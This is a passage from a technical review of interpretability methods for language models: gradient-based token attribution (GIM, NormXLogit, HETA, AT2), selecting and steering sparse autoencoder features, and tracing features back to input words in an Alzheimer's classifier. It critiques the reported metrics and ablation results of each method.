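The first change addresses self-repair. During the backward pass, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax, which makes the weights more even. In the example they become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The third position's larger weight raises the formula's result from 0.0045 to 0.030, ignoring a constant factor of one half from the temperature. This is still far below the joint effect of 0.991. Edin and colleagues found this rule by experiment and report that it tracks the effect of joint ablation more closely than ordinary gradients do.

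The second change concerns layer normalisation, which divides a representation by a measure of its overall size. In a simplified version, two components contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions. Their combined length is 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first component, the length is 4 and the second grows from 0.8 to 1. Ablating one component therefore strengthens the others, which can partly mask the effect of the ablation. GIM treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass.

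The third change corrects double counting. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and one input can affect both. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 gives a query of $4 \times 3 = 12$ and a key of $5 \times 3 = 15$. Setting the input to zero removes their whole product, 180. Multiplying the input by its gradient gives 360, because this counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient here and at two other multiplications in the transformer. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is crude, since a component may contribute mostly to the query or mostly to the key.

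GIM scores each token by multiplying the modified gradient by the difference between the token's vector and the vector for a blank space.

### Which change earns the gain

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six datasets cover yes/no questions (BoolQ), fact checking (FEVER and SciFact), sentiment in tweets and film reviews, and hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows averages over these datasets for GIM, integrated gradients (IG) and the relevance method AttnLRP. Edin and colleagues report sufficiency as a loss, so lower is better in the last three columns.

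| Model | Loss when top words go: IG | AttnLRP | GIM | Loss when only top words stay: IG | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.55 | – | 0.56 | 0.20 | – | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.32 | – | 0.42 | 0.22 | – | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
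| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

GIM is clearly better than integrated gradients on most models, but its lead over AttnLRP is small. On comprehensiveness, GIM wins 17 of the 30 comparisons with AttnLRP and loses 9, and both average 0.69. On sufficiency, which measures the loss from keeping only the top words (lower is better), GIM wins 21 and loses 5, averaging 0.36 against AttnLRP's 0.39. The results also vary by dataset. GIM's largest advantage is in sufficiency on HateXplain with Qwen-2.5 3B, where it scores 0.51 and AttnLRP scores 0.71. On FEVER with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, AttnLRP does better on both measures.

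Edin and colleagues then removed each of GIM's changes in turn. These are averages over five of the models and all six datasets:

| Version | Loss when top words go (higher is better) | Loss when only top words stay (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

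The softmax change, the paper's new idea, matters least of the three. Most of its benefit on sufficiency comes from one model, Qwen-2.5 3B, where removing it raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.53. On the other four models, the average loss rises only from 0.26 to 0.27. The other two changes account for most of the improvement, and both come from earlier research. The halving rule comes from the AttnLRP paper, which may be why the two methods score so similarly. Constant normalisation isn't always an improvement. Removing it improves comprehensiveness on Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.69 to 0.77, although sufficiency gets worse.

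GIM was a larger improvement at finding the connections between model components that produce a behaviour, the task Edin and colleagues mainly designed it for. On a public benchmark, it averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the selected connections preserve performance. The next-best method with complete results, a version of integrated gradients, averaged 1.56, and random selection averaged 0.27. On a second measure, the distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM and integrated gradients did about equally well. Edin and colleagues did not repeat the removals on this benchmark, so the softmax change might matter more there.

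Correcting for self-repair also changes what the score predicts. In the example with two redundant positions, the uncorrected score is near zero, which correctly predicts that removing one of them will do almost nothing. The corrected score is higher, which reflects that the output depends on the pair. The uncorrected score therefore suits someone who plans to delete one word, while the corrected score suits someone who plans to remove a topic from the prompt. Edin and colleagues make the same point, and note that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting attention scores.

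### Asking the output layer about every word

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, use internal information without any backward pass. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\lVert x_i^0\rVert_2 \times z_{\hat y}(x_i^L)$$

NormXLogit scores each token by multiplying two factors. The first is the length of the token's input vector. Rare words tend to have longer vectors, and a longer vector can contribute more when attention adds vectors together. The second is the logit $z_{\hat y}$ for the class that the model predicted, computed by applying the output layer to the token's final representation. A classifier normally applies this layer to a single position, such as the last token in Llama 2, but NormXLogit applies it to every token. In a sentiment classifier, the final representation of "dreadful" would probably give a high logit for "negative".

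Abbasi and colleagues tested the method on BERT, DeBERTa and Llama 2 7B, each fine-tuned for sentiment, logical inference and question answering. Deleting the words the method scored highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.45 on average across these nine combinations, compared with 0.39 for the words integrated gradients scored highest and 0.32 for random words.

They also scored each factor alone. The logit scored 0.44 and the vector length 0.35, so nearly all of the gain comes from the output layer. On Llama 2, multiplying by the vector length made almost no difference on two datasets and lowered the result from 0.378 to 0.363 on the third. On a fourth task, rating the similarity of two sentences, the combination did worse than vector length alone on DeBERTa and worse than the output-layer score alone on Llama 2. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that vector length does well on this task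 because the sentence pairs often start alike and differ in a rarer word near the end.

NormXLogit does less well when only the top words remain. The model's confidence then falls by 0.27 on average, against 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for random words. On logical inference, keeping random words worked better than keeping the words NormXLogit chose, with both Llama 2 and BERT. Abbasi and colleagues explain that the method finds words that matter within their context, and the test removes that context. DecompX, an older method that follows each token's contribution through the layers, also beat NormXLogit on all three classification tasks with BERT. For sentiment, confidence dropped by 0.574 with DecompX and 0.423 with NormXLogit. But DecompX needs a separate implementation for each model design, and it took 2.36 seconds on a 512-token input, compared with 0.36 for NormXLogit.

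A more basic problem is that the model never uses the predictions that NormXLogit reads from the other positions. A high logit shows that a token's final representation looks like evidence for the answer, but the answer may not depend on that representation. Probes have the same weakness. In a model like Llama 2, a word's representation also contains nothing from the text after it, so in "The food was great until it made us ill", the representation of "great" contains no information about the illness.

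### Attention flow, curvature and lost information

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three internal and external measurements. The score of token $i$ for the output token at position $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The flow weight $M_i$ follows attention from the output back to the token through all layers and accounts for the size of the value vectors that the attention carries. These weights sum to 1 over the prompt. The curvature term $S_i$ uses second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes when the token's vector changes. The third term, $I_i$, is the information lost when the token is masked, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the token. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

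Pramanik and colleagues add second derivatives because gradients miss influence where the output is flat, but second derivatives can also be close to zero there. One of the paper's examples is $\log(1+e^u)$, which is nearly flat when $u$ is very negative. At $u = -5$, its first derivative is 0.0067 and its second is 0.0066, so the second derivative reveals no more than the first. Masking makes a larger change to the input and can detect such influence, but only if masking one word is enough to change the output.

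Neither HETA nor GIM solves the toy model with two redundant words. With both words present, the model's output is flat, so the second derivatives are zero, and masking either word alone doesn't change the output. HETA would therefore give both words a score of zero, whatever their flow weights. GIM's corrections don't cover this case because the redundancy comes from a cap on an internal feature, not from attention, normalisation or a product.

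HETA's reported results are far better than those of the other methods. With GPT-J, on a dataset that tests links between distant words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3, and the best of nine alternatives has 2.05. With Llama-3.1 70B, the scores are 9.9 and 1.55. However, the metrics are hard to interpret. Under Zhao and Shan's definition, Soft-NS must lie between 0 and 1, but HETA has 2.31 on the GPT-J test and several other methods have negative values. Pramanik and colleagues must have used a different scale. They also don't apply Huang and Chan's correction for methods that assign higher token scores overall, so part of HETA's lead could come from the size of its token scores.

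Another test has a similar problem. Pramanik and colleagues joined story fragments to science passages and asked a question that only the science passage answers. Their measure adds up the attribution on relevant words in the science passage and subtracts the attribution on the story. Since they describe the scores as summing to 1, the result should lie between −1 and 1. They report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, and values above 2 for four other methods. The published definition can't have produced these numbers, so they are weak evidence even for ranking the methods. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant words, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people.

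Removing parts of HETA on GPT-J gave these results, where the last column is the story-and-science measure:

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Science minus story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| Flow alone | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Second derivatives alone | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| Masking alone | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Second derivatives and masking, no flow | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
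| The same, with equal flow weights | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

Adding the flow weights to the other two terms more than doubles Soft-NC, and no single component appears to account for the gain. However, the last two versions rank all tokens identically, because an equal weight multiplies every score by the same number. Their Soft-NC still differs by 0.42, which suggests that the metric depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

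A separate experiment kept the flow weights and varied the balance between the other two terms. The error on the paper's fidelity measure was 0.179 with masking alone, 0.254 with second derivatives alone, and 0.108 with equal weights. Masking, which needs no access to the model's internals, is therefore more useful than the second derivatives, though adding them seems to reduce the error further.

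### Learning which attention heads to trust

AT2, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on hidden passwords, uses attention weights but doesn't assume that every head is equally informative. If $a_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to token $i$ while the model writes its answer, the token's score is

$$\sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(i)$$

To train the weights $\theta_h$, researchers ablate (delete) parts of many prompts, record how the probability of the answer changes, and fit $\theta$ so that the scores predict those changes. A head whose attention doesn't predict the effect of deletions gets little weight. After training, AT2 can score a new prompt from the attention weights of one run of the model.

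AT2's learned head weights address the main objection to raw attention, which is that a head may attend to a token without that token affecting the answer. The weights are trained on ablation results, so AT2's fidelity depends on how well they carry over to new prompts. AT2 narrowly outperformed the other five existing methods on the hidden-password test, but the comparison didn't include a version of AT2 with equal weights for all heads, so it doesn't show how much the learned weights contributed.

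### Rankings that don't carry over

GIM and HETA each come first in most of their own paper's comparisons. NormXLogit beats its competitors in 7 of 12 tests that delete the top words, but in only 1 of 12 tests that keep only those words. No paper compares its method with the other two or with AT2. Integrated gradients is the only method that appears in all three papers, and its ranking varies too much to compare results across them. On Llama 2 sentiment classification, Abbasi and colleagues found that deleting the words ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered confidence by 0.220, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.256. Huang and Chan, using newer models and their corrected sufficiency test, found that integrated gradients did much better than random scores. In tests by Pramanik and colleagues on links between distant words, integrated gradients beat the ReAgent method by 1.87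 to 1.68 on GPT-J, but lost to it by 0.13 to 1.55 on Llama-3.1 70B.

Reading predictions from intermediate positions also gets mixed results. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, NormXLogit depends on this step to work well. TDD, which also passes internal representations through the output layer, scores negatively on all four models in the story-and-science test. Both results could be right, since the first comes from fine-tuned classifiers and the second from text generation. But someone choosing a method for a new model can't safely rely on either ranking.

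The clearest evidence that internal information raises fidelity comes from the ablations in GIM, because they compare changes to the same gradients on the same prompts. The two changes that matter most are halving the gradients at products and holding the normalisation factor constant. Both correct how gradients account for the network's arithmetic and can be made without knowing what the activations represent.

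### No concept in the explanation

For the same reason, the corrected scores don't identify any concepts, so they still can't show how the model interpreted a word, such as "cabinets" in the earlier example.

Abbasi and colleagues used something close to such information in an experiment on grammar. They masked words whose form depends on another word, as "writes" depends on "sister" in "The sister of doctors writes", and had RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, predict them. They then applied its output layer to the other tokens' representations to get logits for vocabulary words. The logit for "plural" identified the word that determined the masked word's form better than any attribution method they compared, but the logits for two unrelated words did not.

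This suggests that the deciding word's representation contains information about grammatical number, which a single importance score leaves out. Like a probing result, this doesn't show that RoBERTa uses the information to choose the verb.

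## Internal features that match a behaviour but do not control it

Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour with an SAE usually look for features that are active when the behaviour occurs, then ablate those features or steer along them. The search relies on correlation, but ablation and steering only work if the model uses the feature to produce the behaviour.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines how much a feature's ability to predict a behaviour can differ from its effect on that behaviour. In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical search had ranked 39 features by how well their activity predicted the model's confidence in the correct answer on such prompts. Ablating the top feature raised the probability only to 0.353,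 while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, despite changing the activations much less. The 23rd feature had apparently been suppressing the correct answer. The example doesn't show how common this mismatch is, because it was selected only from tasks where choosing features by their effects had worked better than choosing them by the statistical search.

### Scores from activity and a score from gradients

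Guo and colleagues compare six scores computed from recorded activations and the log-probability of the correct answer. One of the six also requires gradients.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely the feature's activity follows the output |
| Rank test | Whether activity tends to be higher or lower in the third of prompts with the highest output than in the third with the lowest |
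| Class-mean difference | The difference in average activity between those two groups |
| Regression coefficient | The slope of the straight line that best predicts the output from the feature |
| FDFI | The feature's importance for predicting the output, after separating features that tend to be active together |
| Intervention attribution | The average effect of an intervention, estimated from gradients |

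FDFI produced the ranking in the Turkish example. The regression coefficient and the attribution can be compared directly, since both predict how much the output changes per unit of steering. Let $h$ be the representation at the last position of the prompt, $d$ the feature's direction and $F$ the output. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d\cdot h,\ F)}{\mathrm{Var}(d\cdot h)}, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[d\cdot\nabla_h F\big]$$

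The coefficient $\beta$ describes how the output differs between prompts, while the attribution $\alpha$ describes how a small push along $d$ would change the output on a given prompt, averaged over prompts.

### What activity cannot determine

Suppose a representation has two entries, and the second is 0 on every recorded prompt. The models $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 100x_2$ then give identical outputs on those prompts, so every activity score is also identical. But steering the second entry by 0.1 does not change the first model's output, while it changes the second model's output by 10.

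Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If steering moves the activations in a direction along which the recorded activations don't vary, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Their experiment compares prompts within groups that share the same task, answer and length. No group has more than 11 prompts, so the prompts in a group differ along at most 10 directions, while each representation has 768 to 4,096 entries. About 99.9% of a typical steering vector's length lies outside the directions the data cover.

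That percentage partly reflects the small groups, since more prompts would cover more directions. The proof also assumes that nothing is known about the function $F$ beyond its smoothness, but anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient and get the missing information.

Even if the recordings cover every direction, the regression can still give the wrong answer. Let $\rho$ be the change that it predicts for an intervention, which is the coefficient multiplied by the average size of the change to the feature. The paper's main theorem splits the difference between this prediction and the attribution into three parts:

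$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ comes from curvature. If $F = x^3$ and the prompts have $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the line between the two outputs has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.

The term $c$ comes from other activity that rises and falls with the feature. In the toy model with "dreadful" and "awful", the feature $g$ records whether "dreadful" is present. Over the four possible prompts, the output averages 4 with "dreadful" and 2 without it, so the regression coefficient for $g$ is 2, even though steering along $g$ does not change the output.

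The term $e$ matters for ablation because ablation changes a feature more on prompts where it is more active. If the output is also more sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity gives the wrong result. In the paper's example, $F = x^2/4$ and the prompts are at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. Setting $x$ to zero changes $F$ by −0.5 on average. The regression happens to predict this correctly, but the attribution predicts −1 because it assumes that a large change in $x$ has the same effect per unit as a tiny one.

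### A steering test with very small steps

Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each model and task, they took the ten features with the largest regression coefficients, which gave 380 feature–task pairs. They then added and subtracted a small amount of each feature on new prompts and measured the change in the output.

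The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the median steering effect, depending on the model. The coefficient had the wrong sign for 50% of pairs on GPT-2, 43% on Gemma-2-2B, 21% on Gemma-2-9B and 40% on Llama. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 pairs and predicted the size of the effect almost exactly.

However, each step was only a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's score. The steps changed the answer's probability by a median of 0.02% to 0.09% of its value, which would move a probability of 50% to at most about 50.05%. With steps this small, any correctly computed gradient should pass the test.

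The wrong signs also need some caution, because random error in the coefficients could by itself produce about 48% to 49% wrong signs. Only 80 pairs had a coefficient and an attribution that were both clearly different from zero, and 22 of those had opposite signs. The evidence for the difference in size is stronger, because random error alone never produced a typical gap as large as the observed one in 20,000 simulations for each model.

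The gap between a feature's coefficient and its attribution depends on which features are tested. A coefficient is a slope per unit, so it can be large even for a feature that barely varies. Selecting the largest coefficients therefore favours features that vary too little to have much effect. The error was still large for features selected by FDFI, whose coefficients were typically 22 to 36 times their attributions.

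With steps of ten standard deviations, the attribution still had the right sign for 379 of the 380 pairs. Guo and colleagues also tried steps equal to one and five times each feature's highest recorded activity. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Features selected by | Step, in maximum activations | Top answer token changed | Attribution wrong by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 2–7% | 7–15% |
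| Coefficient | 5 | 15–34% | 39–60% |
| FDFI | 1 | 5–22% | 4–24% |
| FDFI | 5 | 30–68% | 65–74% |

The attribution becomes much less accurate at the strengths where steering often changes the answer, but it was still closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was for at least 95% of the FDFI pairs. Using it to predict how far a strong intervention will move the output requires checking it at that strength.

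When the researchers ablated single features, the attribution also correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression was at a disadvantage because it used only the last position of the prompt. Many features that affect the answer are active only at earlier positions, so the regression predicted no change for them, which counted as a wrong sign. Averaging over all positions mostly removed this problem, but the regression's predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times too large compared with the attribution.

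### Whether the better score finds better features

Guo and colleagues tested whether the scores lead to different choices by using each one to select up to ten features per task, then ablating the whole set on new prompts. The average size of the resulting change in the answer's log-probability was 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations, depending on the model, for sets chosen by attribution, and less than 0.03 for sets chosen by regression coefficient. Attribution also beat correlation and the rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task.

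Attribution's advantage over FDFI is less certain. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations, but FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference includes zero. FDFI uses no gradients, so a carefully designed activity score can sometimes find features with large effects even though it can't predict those effects.

Attribution was also better at identifying the single feature with the strongest steering effect per unit. At a step of one maximum activation, it ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for FDFI, 1 for the coefficient and an average of about 3 for random choice. At a step of five maximum activations, attribution succeeded in only 5 cases, losing most of its advantage.

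These comparisons give a high score to any set of features whose ablation changes the log-probability a lot, whether the change helps or harms. They don't measure what else the ablation damaged. A set of features that strongly affects the correct answer may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants to remove one error from a model without changing its other behaviour.

A small study of GPT-2 shows another reason why features that closely match a behaviour can have little control over it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, so that the model has to name the recipient. Some SAE features were much more active when a particular person was the recipient. Ablating one of these features lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits, but with fifteen ablated together, the model still preferred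 the correct name on 98% of prompts.

Features with more selective activity tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This result comes from one task on a small, old model, so it may not be typical. It still shows that a feature can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it, like the redundant words and components in earlier examples.

### When a feature's label stops fitting

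Researchers often name a feature from the texts that activate it most, then steer it at one strength to check the name. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried many strengths and also steered several features together.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on text in which an AI disclaims human qualities, so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When the feature was added at a strength of +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at +1000 the disclaimers disappeared (the average length of the model's representations at that layer was about 1,577). The label therefore described the text that activated the feature, but not the effect of adding it.

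On Qwen, only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so the change partly reflects damage to the model. The result was cleaner on Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting a similar feature at a strength of 200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" and the text passed every coherence check. The original label correctly described when the feature is active, but not the effect of steering with it.

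It's unclear how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no additional coherent switch. They say this is because the text had already degenerated at the steering strengths that changed its style, so the screen couldn't establish whether such switches are rare. They also found that common checks for loops and abnormal length missed degeneration in some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Researchers who rely on those checks can therefore count damaged text as successful steering.

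One test involved three Qwen features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three together turned these texts into sentence structures filled with placeholders, even though the features' labels are unrelated to cooking or cars.

Steering three directions also makes a larger total change, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with steering random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts after joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 after random steering. The particular directions therefore mattered, but random steering also reduced vocabulary variety by a third. The experiment shows that the three features jointly matter for ordinary text, but it does not show that they contain the concepts in the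 recipe.

### Features that redirect attention

Some features may have no label that names a word or topic, because they mainly affect where the model attends. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for such roles in the weights, without running any text through the model.

An SAE feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the representation. Ignoring normalisation, four multiplications describe what these vectors connect to:

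$$e_iW_E^\top, \qquad d_iW_U, \qquad d_iW_Q^{(h)}, \qquad d_iW_K^{(h)}$$

The matrix $W_E$ contains the input vectors of all tokens, so the first product shows which tokens tend to activate the feature. The second uses the model's output matrix, $W_U$, and shows which next tokens the feature promotes. The last two show how the feature affects attention head $h$ in the next layer. The query, computed with $W_Q$, determines which positions a given position attends to, and the key, computed with $W_K$, determines which other positions attend to it.

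In "The sister of doctors writes", a feature might change the attention key at "sister" so that a later position can attend to the subject. The feature could influence the choice of "writes" over "write" without directly promoting either word. Steering along it could have different effects in different sentences, depending on the queries at other positions.

Liu and Deng classified a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it matched best were similar to one another and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed, judged by the tokens they promote. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers and over half did in the last. These shares depend on the chosen thresholds, but the pattern across layers stayed similar when Liu and Deng varied them.

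To check the classification, they paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. They ablated both and measured the change in the logit of the token that each feature matched best. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. The weights were therefore a good predictor of which features directly control a word.

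A feature that fails the semantic test doesn't necessarily direct attention. It might instead pass information to a later feed-forward block or do very little. The weights show which connections are possible, but their effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Liu and Deng report that features are most involved in attention in the middle layers, where fewer Gemma features match recognisable output tokens. Selecting only features with a clear verbal label could therefore miss part of the mechanism.

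### The dispute over steering with SAEs

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested whether steering an SAE feature makes a model write about the concept in the feature's label. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The benchmark combines the ratings as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{fluency}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{concept}}}$$

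A text that scores 0 on any of the three criteria gets 0 overall, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the user. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark used the wrong features and labels. Its labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models describe features after reading the texts that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

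For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had the tag. They scored each pair of feature and tag with a version of the F1 measure, which combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

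Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a missed post. This weighting favours features that are rarely active outside their topic. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and kept the 50 best pairs.

They also removed features with a low output score, a measure from Arad and colleagues (2025) of whether a feature affects the tokens it seems to represent. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all.

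With these changes, features from several Stack Exchange sites scored about as high on Gemma-2-9B as LoRA, the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline. They still scored below prompting, so the paper's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines doesn't extend to the simplest one.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, so short tags such as "baseball" may be easier to write about than the old labels. But easier labels don't explain the whole improvement, because the selected features still steered better than random features when Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old Neuronpedia labels.

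The two papers answer different questions. AxBench shows that a feature chosen by its automatic label may not steer the model well. The reply shows that an SAE also contains features that do steer well, and that people with labelled data and time to tune the steering strength can find some of them.

More surprisingly, features selected only by their activity, without the output score, worked nearly as well, which seems to conflict with the findings of Guo and colleagues. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. A feature can make a model write about baseball by promoting any of many baseball words, but to change the answer to an arithmetic problem, it has to affect one particular token in the right direction.

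Gemma's design may also make activity a better guide to steering. Liu and Deng note that Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and that the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features are closely aligned. A feature that is active on baseball words will therefore tend to promote them too. In Llama, where the two matrices differ, early features match input tokens but not output tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only Gemma, so activity might be a worse guide on other models.

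### Matching the evidence to the intervention

Measuring an effect instead of a correlation doesn't solve the problem if the effect comes from a different intervention than the one used to change the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, is an influential example. In earlier work, researchers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original representation at one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. A large recovery suggested that the fact was stored at that layer and should be edited there.

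Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They also tried variants of the editing task designed to resemble tracing more closely. In one variant, the tracing result was related to edit success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

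Tracing and editing are both interventions, but tracing restores information on its way to the answer, while editing changes weights so that the model produces a new answer. A layer can be a good place to overwrite a fact even if the original information doesn't depend much on it.

Later work suggests localisation can still help if it identifies the right part of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared edits to the components that look up a fact with edits to the components that tracing-style methods select by their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question took a different form or someone tried to retrain the model on the removed fact.

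OpenAI began selecting SAE features by their estimated effect on a model's responses in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025). Its researchers had previously compared a model before and after fine-tuning, chosen the features whose activity had changed most, and steered them to see which ones caused bad behaviour. The newer method needs only one model. It uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to good and bad responses, then selects the features whose contributions differ most between the two.

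The selected features steered the behaviour more strongly than features chosen by differences in activity. Like Guo and colleagues' attribution, the gradient estimate is a first-order approximation. OpenAI's researchers therefore used it to narrow the list of features, then steered each remaining one while generating new responses to see whether the behaviour changed.

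## Tracing internal features back to input words in an Alzheimer's classifier

Knowing that a feature affects an output doesn't show which input words activated it. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, try to trace features back to words in a classifier that detects cognitive impairment from patient records. They object to token-level attribution because different methods give conflicting results for the same input. They think this happens because activations mix unrelated concepts. SAEs are meant to separate those concepts, but they don't score how important each input word is. The framework therefore scores the SAE features and then passes those scores back to the words.

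### From a patient record to an explanation

The records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study launched in 2003. Mamalakis and colleagues turned the data of 2,791 participants into text, with sentences such as "The patient's sex is: male" followed by vital signs and the results of memory, drawing and everyday-function tests. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to tell patients from healthy controls. It did best of the six models they tried, with 72% accuracy. The paper calls the patient group "Alzheimer's", but in ADNI these people have mild cognitive impairment, which can precede the disease.

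They then trained an SAE on the model's 22nd and last layer. Each representation there has 768 entries, and the SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times as many. It keeps only the most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. The training data contained 200,000 tokens, about eight per feature, which is very little for learning thousands of separate concepts. Mamalakis and colleagues preferred this type of SAE partly because its features separated patients from controls most clearly in a plot. They don't name individual features or check that each one stands for a single concept.

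Six attribution methods score the activations, once with the SAE and once without it: feature ablation, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over noisy baselines), layer conductance, gradient × activation, and raw activation, which uses the activation itself as the importance score.

A second network, the optimiser, merges the six results into one explanation. It is trained to keep that explanation close to their weighted average while doing well on measures of stability and sparseness. The main version is a small transformer, and the alternative is a diffusion network. The design comes from *Solving the enigma* (Mamalakis, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2024), whose stated goals were faithfulness and comprehensibility.

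### The chain rule from features to words

Let $a_i$ be the activity of feature $i$, $\psi_i$ its importance score, $h$ the last-layer representation and $x_k$ an entry of the input. The score of that entry is

$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k} = \sum_i \psi_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_k}$$

An input entry gets a high score if increasing it would activate important features. A real token has many entries, but one number per token is enough for an example. Suppose that $x_2 > x_1 > 0$, that the layer passes both numbers on unchanged, and that two features determine the output:

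$$a_1 = x_1, \qquad a_2 = x_2 - x_1, \qquad y = 3a_1 + a_2$$

With gradients as the feature scores, $\psi_1 = 3$ and $\psi_2 = 1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through feature 1 | $3 \times 1 = 3$ | $3 \times 0 = 0$ |
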